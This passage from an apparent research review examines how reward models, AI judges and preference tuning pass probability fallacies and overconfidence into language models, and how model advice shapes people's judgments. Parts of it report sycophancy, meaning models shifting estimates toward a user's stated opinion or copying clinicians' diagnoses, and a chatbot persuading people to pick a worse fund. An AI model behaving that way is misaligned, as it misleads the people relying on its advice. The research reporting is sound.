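Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and the reward model inherits some of that model's biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. They had each reward model score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

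The pattern held more widely. Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships lower. The difference was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40–0.43).

To rule out other causes, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between them narrowed early in training, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even that many did not close the gap between reward models built on Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma. The starting models had already been through their developers' post-training, but the difference also appeared in the probabilities the pretrained versions assigned to the same words.

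This experiment tested values, not judgments of probability. Still, it shows that identical preference data can produce reward models with different biases, so finding a fallacy in a reward model would not prove that raters caused it. A base model that favours "feminist bank teller" over "bank teller" could pass that bias on to a reward model built from it, and preference data that rarely mention probability would do little to remove it. A chatbot built on the same base model could then start with the same fallacy, and the reward model could reinforce it.

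Comparing reward models trained on the same preference data but built on different base models would help identify the source of the fallacy. The reward models should all share the fallacy if it comes from raters, but differ in the same way as their base models if it comes from pretraining.

### A proposal about raters under stress

Raters' judgments might also depend on their working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who label distressing material for long periods may start to prefer different answers, such as emotionally intense ones. If stress shifts many raters' preferences in the same direction, the error is systematic, and collecting more labels would not remove it.

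Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis with five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, rather than a finding. They note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators rather than from people who compare chatbot answers. Their hypothesis concerns emotional style, not conjunctions, base rates or streaks. Testing whether tired raters neglect base rates more would require records of workload and breaks, which public preference datasets usually lack.

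### Confidence before and after tuning

The best-documented effect of preference fine-tuning on probabilities is worse calibration, meaning that a model's confidence matches its accuracy less closely. OpenAI found in 2023 that RLHF harmed GPT-4's calibration. This finding concerned the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers, not the confidence it expressed in words.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They compared an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF, and an instruction-tuned Tulu 2 7B before and after DPO, so both comparisons isolate the preference stage. The models gave a range of confidence scores before preference fine-tuning and nearly always gave high ones after it.

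They then tested whether reward models give higher rewards for stated confidence alone. They took pairs of identical answers and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 for one copy and from 0 to 3 for the other. The reward models consistently gave the confident copy a higher reward, even when raters had originally rejected the answer. When the researchers attached high confidence to the worse of two different answers and low confidence to the better one, the worse answer received the higher reward much more often than before.

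It is unclear whether raters caused this. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets generally contain no explicit confidence scores, so raters had probably never compared answers that included them. The reward models may have generalised from raters' preference for assertive prose, or learned to associate confidence with quality in pretraining.

One of the researchers' two remedies changes the reward during tuning:

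new reward = reward without the confidence line + 2 × (that reward − running average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

When an answer scores 1 point below the running average, a stated confidence of 90% lowers the score by another 0.8 points (2 × −1 × 0.4), and a stated confidence of 10% raises it by 0.8. For an answer 1 point above average, the signs reverse. Expressing high confidence therefore raises the score only when the answer is above average.

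The other remedy retrains the reward model to reward high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, it reduced Llama 3's average gap between confidence and accuracy by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary RLHF, and raised accuracy by 2.73 points.

Both remedies treat the preferred answer as the good one, which limits their use against fallacies. If a reward model scores the incorrect "90%" above the correct "9%" on the mammogram problem, the new formula rewards the chatbot for being more confident in the mistake.

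More recent work shows that overconfidence can also arise without preference data. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Models rewarded only for correct answers became overconfident, because nothing penalised them for being sure when wrong. Models rewarded using the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), were well calibrated. This pattern held for most models and datasets tested. Overconfidence in a finished chatbot is therefore not evidence of biased raters, and developers can reduce it by choosing a different reward.

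### Why overconfidence is a different error

Overconfidence is a mismatch between confidence and accuracy over many answers. The three fallacies are specific mistakes in probabilistic reasoning about conjunctions, base rates and streaks. A model can have either problem without the other. A model that is 95% confident in its answers to 1,000 trivia questions but gets 70% right is overconfident, but it hasn't committed any of these fallacies. A model that commits the conjunction fallacy on 80% of questions, and assigns each answer a 20% chance of being right, is perfectly calibrated even though most of its answers are wrong.

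Confidence in an answer is different from the probability that the answer states. A model can be certain that a woman with a positive mammogram has a 9% chance of cancer, and be right. A reward model could conceivably mistake a high stated probability for high confidence and so favour an answer of 90%, but Leng and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this, because their scores described confidence in an answer.

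### Expert raters and AI judges

It is unclear how much current preference data comes from ordinary raters, experts or AI judges (models that evaluate other models' answers). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan to use AI to help oversee sufficiently powerful future systems, rather than relying only on people. It gives no figures for preference data.

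Using experts as raters would not automatically solve the problem, since physicians and gynaecologists also make errors in probability. Raters hired for their medical knowledge may still need training in it.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists several known biases of AI judges, including preferences for longer answers and for answers in a certain position, and a tendency to overlook faulty reasoning when the final result is correct. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, AI judges preferred the version that agreed more with the user in about 75–85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%. Replacing people with AI judges could therefore strengthen some biases.

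*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested an AI judge, Jev, on a conjunction question. Jev, which returns a probability for each option it is offered, had to choose whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. It chose correctly all 500 times on the original problem and incorrectly all 500 times on an edited version with the same logic. Reversing the order of the options never changed its choice. Because the 500 responses are repeats of one question, we can't learn much from them about how often Jev makes the error in general, but they are another sign that famous questions make poor tests. The researchers asked Jev the question directly, so we don't know how it would judge two written answers.

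Using several AI judges may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one version of Jev made when grading answers to health questions. Three other AI judges repeated its error in 55.8% of their verdicts on those cases, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

Models can learn these shared mistakes in training. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trained two language models on the verdicts of four AI judges. At the judges' default settings, the models learned 7–19 wrong answers per 100 training questions because a judge had accepted them. A much stricter threshold cut this to about one, but the models then withheld answers they knew on 20–44 of every 100 new questions. When one judge rejected a correct answer, most of the others also rejected it in 61–88% of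 cases.

This is the clearest evidence that a trained model can learn a judge's errors, although it concerns AI judges and questions of fact. If several judges all neglect base rates, a developer could collect unanimous verdicts in favour of the answer 90%.

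## Training models on deliberately biased or coherent labels

Researchers who choose the preference labels themselves can push a model towards a bias or away from one. Horter and colleagues simulated raters who usually favoured biased answers, and the tuned model gave almost only biased answers. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) ranked answers by how well they followed Bayes' rule, and the tuned model's probabilities became more consistent. Neither experiment shows which way preference fine-tuning pushes models in practice, because no human rater supplied the labels.

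### When three raters in four prefer the biased answer

Horter and colleagues took multiple-choice questions designed to bring out cognitive biases and reduced each to two answers, one correct and one showing the bias. In the main experiment, each training question appeared in four comparisons of the same two answers, and the biased answer won three, as if 75% of raters shared the bias.

The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, starting from Mistral 7B, and used it to tune a copy of Mistral 7B by reinforcement learning. Mistral 7B is a base model and they skipped instruction tuning, so the experiment isolates the effect of preference tuning. On 2,900 test questions from the larger of two question sets, the model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before tuning and 1.8% of the time after.

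Labels that favoured the biased answer 75% of the time had produced a model that gave it nearly 100% of the time. The theory of RLHF predicts this when tuning is strong. A 75% win rate implies a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, in favour of the biased answer. The penalty for moving away from the starting model had a weight of only 0.04, so the optimisation strength was 1/0.04, or 25. In the ideal tuned model, the odds of the biased answer are therefore multiplied by 3^25, or about 850 billion. At strength 1, accuracy on a question that the model gets right 42.4% of the time before tuning would fall only to about 20%.

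This calculation is only a rough guide because the researchers used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question (four here), and training favours those that score above the group's average. GRPO normally rescales the scores within each group, so a narrow majority of raters can influence the model almost as much as a wide one.

When the biased answer won only half the comparisons, accuracy rose slightly after tuning, from 42.4% to 47.9%. With evenly split labels, the best-fitting reward gap between the two answers is zero, so training does not consistently favor either one. The rise may have come from the reward's bonus for a readable choice of A or B, which a base model does not always give, rather than from a change in bias.

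The model could have averaged near 50% by being firmly right on some questions and firmly wrong on others, rather than undecided on every question. At strength 25, an accidental reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 12.

### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

Horter and colleagues' remedy is to have another language model judge how likely it is that the chosen answer reflects a bias. Each comparison then gets its own weight in the reward model's training:

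weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (threshold − judged probability of bias)))

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−weight × (reward of chosen answer − reward of rejected answer))))

On the large question set, k was 30 and the threshold was 0.40, so a comparison whose winner has a 30% chance of being biased gets a weight of 0.95, and one with a 50% chance gets 0.05. In the usual theory, this weight represents rater consistency, which standard training assumes is the same for every comparison.

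With this formula, a minority of correct labels can outweigh a biased majority. If there are three biased comparisons for each correct one, the reward model learns to favour the correct answer when the correct comparison has more than three times the weight of each biased one. In the example, the correct comparison has a weight of 0.95, and the three biased ones have a combined weight of about 0.14.

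Lowering all the weights equally does not help, because the majority stays the same. Horter and colleagues tried fixed weights of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, and a random weight for each question, but accuracy stayed at about 1.7%. They also tried judging only whether the question was likely to provoke a bias, ignoring which answer the rater chose. This failed for the same reason, since every comparison on a question then gets a similar weight.

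With the full remedy, accuracy was much higher at every level of bias they tried.

| Share of comparisons won by the biased answer | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 75% | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 83% | 1.8% | 53.5% |
| Varied at random between questions | 49.3% | 83.7% |

The 67.6% accuracy is 25.2 percentage points higher than the untrained model's, even though most of the training labels were wrong. The remedy also raised the accuracy of a second base model, Qwen3 8B, from 45.8% before training to 60.0%. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the reweighted Mistral model did about as well as the untrained one.

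### How much depends on the judge

The average of 67.6% comes from results that were nearly all-or-nothing. For 21 of the 29 biases in the large set, the judge identified the more biased answer over 85% of the time, and reweighting improved accuracy by more than 80 points over ordinary training. For the four biases on which the judge was right less than 55% of the time, reweighting improved accuracy by at most 1 point.

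Horter and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the method tolerates a noisy judge. They added random noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, and found that the weights still separated good comparisons from bad ones more strongly when the judge was right than when it was wrong. But they only recalculated the weights and did not retrain the model. The results for individual biases are better evidence, and they suggest that a judge does nothing to correct a bias it cannot recognise.

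On the large set, the judge was Mistral 7B Instruct, a small model that tended to misidentify the biased answer for some types of bias. To correct this, the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each type to find the ones the judge got wrong, then reversed its scores on those types. This correction requires knowing which bias each question tests, and ordinary preference data don't include that label.

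The researchers used GPT-5.2 Thinking for the smaller question set, where it identified the biased answer 98% of the time without this correction. A judge that accurate could relabel the comparisons itself, and the researchers did not test whether reweighting works better than relabeling. Reweighting seems most useful when the judge is informative but too unreliable to replace the raters.

### Which biases the experiment covers

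The large set does not test the conjunction fallacy, base-rate neglect or the gambler's fallacy. The closest biases it includes are conservatism and the availability heuristic. The set comes from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), which chose 30 biases from a list of 188, mainly by how often management publications mention them. Horter and colleagues used all of these except stereotyping, which they considered a social bias.

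Unlike the mammogram problem, many of these questions have no correct answer. In the test of anchoring, a marketing manager decides what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. One version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. Because no share is correct, Malberg and colleagues measure bias by how much a model's answer shifts between the versions with and without that first question. Horter and colleagues used this measure to label the least biased option as correct and the most biased one as wrong, so "accuracy" on the large set means choosing the option with the lowest bias score.

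The training and test questions also share templates. Malberg and colleagues wrote one for each bias, and a language model filled in the details for 200 management situations. A tuned model could do well by learning a separate rule for each template, such as moving away from any number mentioned first. That would explain why the results for individual biases were close to all or nothing.

The three fallacies appear only in the smaller set, the BRU questions by Zhong and colleagues, which have definite correct answers. Horter and colleagues kept 21 of the 205 questions for testing, split so that each bias made up about the same share of the test questions as of the training questions. This implies about four test questions on base rates, two on the gambler's fallacy and one or two on conjunctions.

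On these 21 questions, ordinary training on the biased labels reduced accuracy to about 10%, and reweighting raised it to 49.2%. The difference between the two methods is statistically significant, but the reweighted model's 8.3-point lead over the untrained model is not. The experiment therefore does not show that reweighting made the model better at probability than it was before training. The result is also unstable, since what appears to be the same method scored 54.6% in a separate comparison of formulas.

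The drop to 10% is the most relevant result for the three fallacies. It suggests that a consistent majority of biased labels can override whatever the base model learned from textbooks, though the sample is too small to estimate the effect for any one fallacy. The training data were also extreme, because every question concerned a bias and had the same majority in favour of the wrong answer. Real preference data mix a few such questions with many others, and raters may prefer the correct answer to some of them.

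### Ranking answers by Bayes' rule

Atwell and colleagues chose labels to reward coherent probabilities. They studied three tasks: predicting how a conversation will end, judging whether an action is moral, and judging whether behaviour is socially acceptable in some country. Many of these questions have no agreed answer, so the researchers checked each model against its own estimates.

Suppose a model puts the chance that a negotiation will end in a deal at 30%. It also estimates that both sides would show willingness to compromise in 80% of negotiations that end in a deal and 40% of those that don't. (These numbers are invented.) If both sides do show it, Bayes' rule gives:

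P(deal, given willingness to compromise) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 46%

If the model answers 80% when asked directly, its answer differs by 34 percentage points from the one its other estimates imply. The researchers call the typical size of this gap the Bayesian error. It averaged about 31 percentage points across six models when the models were asked for a probability directly.

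Their method BayesDPO compares two candidate answers to the same question and labels the one closer to the Bayesian figure as preferred. In the example, 50% would be preferred to 80%. The labels require no human judgments, and the rest is ordinary DPO. A second method, BayesSFT, uses supervised fine-tuning on 600 of the model's own most coherent answers.

The researchers tuned only one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and both methods significantly reduced its Bayesian error. They also measured sycophancy as the change in the model's log-odds when the user states an opinion about the outcome. The table shows this change for a single answer to each question and for five sampled answers.

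| Version of Llama 3.2 1B | Single answer | Five sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1.161 | 0.505 |
| After BayesSFT | 0.776 | 0.774 |
| After BayesDPO | 0.696 | 0.344 |

A change of 1.161 would raise an estimate of 50% to 76%, and one of 0.696 would raise it to 67%. BayesDPO reduced sycophancy on both measures, while BayesSFT increased it on one. The reduction may not come from learning Bayes' rule, because the training used the same target probability whether or not the user had stated an opinion, which directly teaches a model to ignore opinions. To separate the two effects, a researcher could repeat BayesDPO with the ranking reversed, so that the less coherent answer is preferred, and check whether sycophancy still falls.

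Coherence is also a weaker standard than accuracy. A model that puts the base rate of breast cancer among women at 50% is coherent if it answers 91% to the mammogram problem. Rewarding coherence could fix a model that has learned a base rate and fails to use it, as GPT-4o seemed to do in some of Li and Rui's tests, but it cannot correct a wrong base rate.

### Learning from an ideal reasoner

When researchers can calculate the correct probability, they can train a model on it directly. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines models that Qiu and colleagues had tuned to recommend flights. The tuning was supervised, with no comparisons between answers, so the results are evidence about the choice of labels and not about preference fine-tuning.

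In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the user wanted. The user has fixed but hidden preferences about price, duration, departure time and stops. One version of Gemma 2 9B was trained on the user's actual choices, and the other on the recommendations of a program that applies Bayes' rule to the choices seen so far.

The version trained to imitate the Bayesian program agreed with the program's final recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on users' actual choices. The untuned model's agreement was close to the 33% expected by chance. This measure favours the version trained to imitate the program, and the program itself identifies the user's actual choice only 81% of the time.

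Still, a plausible explanation is that nobody can know what the user likes in the first round, so the user's actual choice is partly noise to the model, while the program's recommendation depends only on the available evidence. The mammogram problem is similar. Each woman either has cancer or doesn't, so a model has to see many outcomes to learn that the probability is 9%. A label of 9% gives the model that probability in every example.

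Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested whether the Bayesian version had learned more than how to pick flights. They could read estimates of the user's preferences from its internal activity. When they replaced these estimates, its recommendations tended to change, or stay the same, as Bayes' rule required. It scored 77% on this test, compared with 52% for the version trained on actual choices and about 50% for chance. Feeding the Bayesian version's internal estimates into the exact formula gave recommendations only 2 points more accurate than its own, so its remaining errors came mostly from imperfect estimates.

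Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning with a reward based on the true probability:

reward = 1 − (stated probability − true probability)²

For the mammogram problem, an answer of 9% would earn a reward of 1, 15% would earn 0.996, and 90% would earn 0.34. This reward, unlike a preference label, depends on how far off each answer is.

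Sun and colleagues tuned Qwen3 8B on hail forecasts, clinical notes and tables of artificial data. In all three, the model's probabilities became more useful for making decisions, but its own decisions improved much less. The researchers asked for each decision in a separate conversation, with stated costs for a false alarm and a missed case. If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed case costs 9, the model should act whenever the probability exceeds 10%. A model can correctly estimate a probability of 9% and still act, even though that is below the threshold.

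Rewarding only good decisions had the opposite effect. It improved the decisions but did little to improve the probabilities. Training on a mix of the two kinds of question improved both decisions and probabilities. A developer who rewards correct probabilities should therefore not assume that the model's advice will improve too.

### Transfer to other questions

All of these experiments tested models mainly on the kinds of questions they had trained on. Atwell and colleagues used the same three tasks for training and testing, and Tsvilodub and colleagues studied only flight recommendations, although they varied the order and reliability of the evidence. Atwell and colleagues report that Qiu and colleagues' original study found benefits beyond the training task. Sun and colleagues found that better decisions carried over to new costs and to problems with a third option, deferring the decision,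 but they did not train a model on one subject and test it on another.

Horter and colleagues tested transfer with a bias once, by giving the reweighted model trained on BRU 100 anchoring questions from the large set. It chose the less biased answer 44.3% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the untrained model. The improvement is statistically significant, but the score is still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

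These experiments do not show whether raters' habits on other topics would carry over to questions about probability. Testing this would require tuning a model on ordinary conversations with altered labels, then measuring the three fallacies on questions not in the training data.

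## People who take probability advice from models

A model's fallacies do harm when people act on its answers, but people may ignore the advice, correct it, or take it as confirmation of a mistake they had already made. No published experiment seems to have measured whether a language model's advice changes how often people commit the conjunction fallacy or the gambler's fallacy. For base-rate neglect, one experiment used an adviser designed to commit the fallacy, and a small one used a simpler kind of AI than a language model.

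### An assistant told to neglect base rates

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 991 people to one of three forecasting assistants. In November 2023, each person made six forecasts for the end of December, such as the number of commercial flights in operation worldwide. The first assistant was GPT-4 Turbo, told to start from the base rates of similar past events and to follow other habits of exceptional forecasters. The second was the same model made deliberately bad, with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had DaVinci-003, an older model told not to give forecasts.

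When the researchers asked the two GPT-4 assistants for forecasts directly, the bad one was less accurate on all six questions. It overestimated the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea by 471%, compared with 20% for the good one. Yet people did about equally well with either assistant. The table shows their errors, scaled to make the questions comparable.

| Measure of error | Control assistant | Good assistant | Bad assistant |
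|---|---|---|---|
| Average person, six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average person, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group median, six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group median, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Over all six questions, the good assistant reduced the average error by 24% and the bad one by 28%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The good assistant did no better largely because of one question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a very large number that measures the network's computing power. Many people guessed far too low, perhaps because they confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price. The bad assistant's users gave much higher forecasts, which happened to be closer. Without this question, the good assistant reduced the error by 41% and the bad one by 29%, a statistically significant difference. But Schoenegger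 and colleagues decided to drop the question only after seeing the results, so this comparison is weaker evidence.

Even the bad assistant probably helped by preventing wild guesses. Its own forecast for the number of flights was 46% too high, which is much closer than a guess that is off by a factor of ten. But wild guesses hardly affect the median error, which, without the Bitcoin question, was nearly twice as large with the bad assistant as in the control group. All six of the bad assistant's own forecasts were too high, so it may have pushed its users' forecasts up too, and errors in the same direction don't cancel out across a group.

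The experiment therefore doesn't show that base-rate neglect in an adviser is harmless. It had no group without AI, and participants forecast quantities rather than probabilities, so it could not measure whether they themselves neglected base rates in the way the mammogram problem tests.

### Clinicians and GPT-4 on the same patients

Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, compared GPT-4 with 553 clinicians who had taken part in an earlier survey. Both estimated a patient's probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. GPT-4 answered each case 100 times. The table gives the median estimates.

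| Case | Before test: correct | Clinicians | GPT-4 | After positive test: correct | Clinicians | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 80% | 72% | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 1% | 3–9% | 50% | 8% |
| Cardiac ischaemia (poor blood flow to the heart) | 1–4% | 10% | 3% | 2–11% | 70% | 69% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% | 20% | 26% | 0–8% | 80% | 90% |
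| Hypothetical disease, numbers supplied | – | – | – | 2% | 95% | 2% |

In every case, GPT-4's average error was smaller than the clinicians' both before the test and after a negative result. After a positive result, it was much more accurate than the clinicians on breast cancer and the hypothetical disease, about as accurate on pneumonia and cardiac ischaemia, and less accurate on the urinary tract infection.

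The ischaemia case resembles base-rate neglect. GPT-4's initial estimate of 3% was good, but it raised the estimate to 69% after the test result. That multiplies the odds by about 72, while the correct ranges imply a factor of 2 or 3. The clinicians' medians imply a factor of 21, so they overreacted to the test less than GPT-4 did, though their initial estimate was worse.

The clinicians never saw GPT-4's answers, so the study doesn't test advice, but it suggests what advice could do. A clinician who puts the chance of breast cancer at 50% would have reason to reconsider after seeing GPT-4's answer of 8%. But if a clinician puts the chance of ischaemia at 70%, seeing GPT-4's answer of 69% would probably make them more confident in an estimate that is badly wrong.

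### Effects of advice on people's own errors

In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI adviser can change people's base-rate neglect. They told 46 people in Britain that, in Europe, colds are extremely common, influenza is common and dengue fever is very rare. Each person then diagnosed 120 invented patients from vague symptoms. After each diagnosis, they saw an AI's diagnosis and could change their answer. The AI was a simple classifier rather than a language model. The researchers trained one version on equal numbers of cases of each disease and another mostly on dengue cases. Both versions were right in exactly half the cases people saw.

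Advice from the balanced version reduced the odds that people chose dengue over a cold by about 21%, while advice from the skewed version raised them by about 58%. People using the skewed version also came to choose dengue more often in their first answers, before they saw any advice. They seem to have picked up the AI's bias toward dengue, even though they switched to its answer only 12% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, compared with 55% for the balanced version.

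The result is suggestive, but the sample is small. Even the balanced version diagnosed dengue about as often as colds, so it didn't match the base rates people had read about. An adviser that matched them might have reduced people's base-rate neglect further.

Larger experiments have tested other biases. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the behavioural research company BIT randomly assigned 3,793 British and American adults to different kinds of access to Gemini 2.5 Flash or to none. One scenario comes close to base-rate neglect because it sets a known rate against a single vivid experience. A taxi driver can take a route that makes drivers late 15% of the time or one that makes them late 11% of the time. The driver takes the better route and either arrives on time or gets stuck behind a truck. Without AI, the share of participants who chose the worse route for the next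 trip was 32 percentage points higher after the delay than after the on-time trip. The gap was 10 points among participants who had to consult the model.

The model also reduced two other biases, but it made people more susceptible to the decoy effect, which people without AI did not show. Its answers identified the decoy as a sales trick but sometimes still recommended the option the trick was meant to sell. When BIT took the AI away and gave people new scenarios, those who had used it did no better than those who had not. Of the people who had to consult the model, 70% finished, against 94% of those without AI, which makes all of these comparisons less certain.

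Wyszynski, Westermann and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Improves Decision-Making*, also found less bias after people talked to ChatGPT. Their 434 participants answered before and after the conversation, but no control group answered twice without it, so part of the improvement could come from answering a second time. A version of ChatGPT set up to encourage reflection worked no better than the ordinary one. In the taxi scenario, too, a model that gave advice reduced the bias more than one that only encouraged people to reflect.

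People will also make an obvious mistake when a chatbot recommends it. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Betting on "feminist bank teller" instead of "bank teller" is the same kind of mistake, because that bet can never win when the simpler one loses. A persuasive chatbot could plausibly lead people to make that mistake too.

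AI advice also makes people more willing to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people declined to answer 36% of the time in one experiment and 44% in another when they had no AI, but almost never when they could ask one. People who would otherwise say they don't know how likely an unfamiliar risk is may therefore give a number.

People don't always follow advice from a model they trust. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people rated chatbot advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones. But people advised by a chatbot donated no differently to charity from people who had talked to a human or received no advice. This result may not apply to probability advice, since people may hold firmer views about charity than about the probability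 of a disease.

### When the user's question contains the error

Tests of models usually present a problem without suggesting an answer. Real users add their own views. For example, someone might ask, "My mammogram was positive and the test catches 90% of cancers, so I'm 90% likely to have it. What should I do now?" A model that solves the problem when no answer is suggested could still accept the user's 90%.

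GPT-4 seems to have made a mistake of this kind in the urinary tract infection case. The question described the patient as having an infection, when the patient had bacteria in the urine without symptoms. Some clinicians noticed the error, but GPT-4 missed it and probably based its answer on the stated diagnosis.

Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested systematically whether a biased user makes a model more biased. They used decision problems for nine biases, including anchoring and the availability heuristic but none of the three fallacies. For each problem, eight tuned models answered under three conditions:

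- The model saw only the problem.
- A neutral message from a user came first.
- A message from a user who showed one of the nine biases came first.

The researchers paired every user bias with every tested bias 300 times, which gave 24,300 biased messages. Three models checked that each message sounded natural and showed the intended bias. One of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was also among the eight models tested.

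The difference between the first two conditions measures the effect of having a conversation at all, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of the user's bias. The scores below run from 0 (no bias) to 1.

| Model | Problem only | Neutral user | Biased user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.424 | 0.485 | 0.446 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.367 | 0.414 | 0.407 |
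| Phi-4 | 0.437 | 0.488 | 0.470 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.342 | 0.400 | 0.372 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

Six of the eight models were more biased with a biased user than with no user message. This doesn't show that users passed on their biases, because a neutral message also raised the score in seven models, and in most models it raised the score more than the biased message did. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding a neutral message raised the score by 0.086, and replacing it with a biased one lowered the score by 0.035.

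A biased message had about the same effect whether or not the user's bias matched the one the problem tested, so users didn't pass on their own particular bias. The main exception to the general pattern was the planning fallacy, or underestimating how long a task will take, which increased in all eight models when the user was biased. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that models resist a bias when the user states it bluntly, but not an optimistic schedule, because it sounds ordinary. If so, base-rate neglect might spread in the same way, since "the test is accurate, so I'm probably ill" sounds ordinary too.

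The score counts a bias in either direction, so a model whose answers merely became more erratic in conversation would also score higher. The researchers attribute differences between models to how developers aligned them. They can't test this, because the models differ in many other ways and the study included no base models. The safest conclusion is that a model's score on isolated problems is a poor guide to how biased it will be in conversation.

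A user may influence a model more by stating a conclusion than by showing a bias. In *BASIL*, a user's opinion about an outcome was enough to shift a small model's probability. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a medical trial in which the model either answered first or saw the clinician's diagnoses before answering. In an analysis of 58 cases, the model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. Some of the repeated diagnoses may have been correct, but a model that copies a clinician's diagnoses is little use for checking them.

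### Advisers with the same errors and advisers with different ones

Suppose someone gets 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions about probability wrong, and an adviser gets 20 wrong. When they agree, the person accepts the answer. When they disagree, the person works through the problem properly and gets it right. The only errors left are on the questions they both got wrong.

| Adviser | Questions both get wrong | Disagreements | Errors left |
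|---|---|---|---|
| Errs only where the person does | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Errs independently of the person | 6 | 38 | 6 |
| Errs only where the person is right | 0 | 50 | 0 |

All three advisers are 80% accurate, so a test of the adviser alone would rate them equally.

When a person averages their numerical estimate with a model's, different errors can cancel out even if nobody checks either estimate. Suppose the correct probability is 20%, and a person who neglects the base rate estimates 50%. Averaging that with 45% from a model that also neglects the base rate gives 47.5%. Averaging it with 5% from a model that gives the base rate too much weight gives 27.5%, which is closer to the truth than either estimate. Such a model is plausible, since most of the finished models in Laubrock's test gave a stated base rate too much weight.

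People and models share some errors, but two models share more. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared groups of three human raters with a model. The humans were right 62.5% of the time and the model 65.3%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 13% of questions, but both were wrong on 21–22%. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models from different developers, so asking a second chatbot is a weaker check than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among more accurate models.

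A hospital would struggle to prove that its clinicians and a model err independently. Amoei and colleagues give an invented example in which clinicians are wrong on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases. Amoei and colleagues propose rejecting a model unless the hospital can be confident that the actual rate is at most 1.2 times that. Even a model whose errors were independent of the clinicians' would pass this test only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases, and 60% of the time with 20,000.

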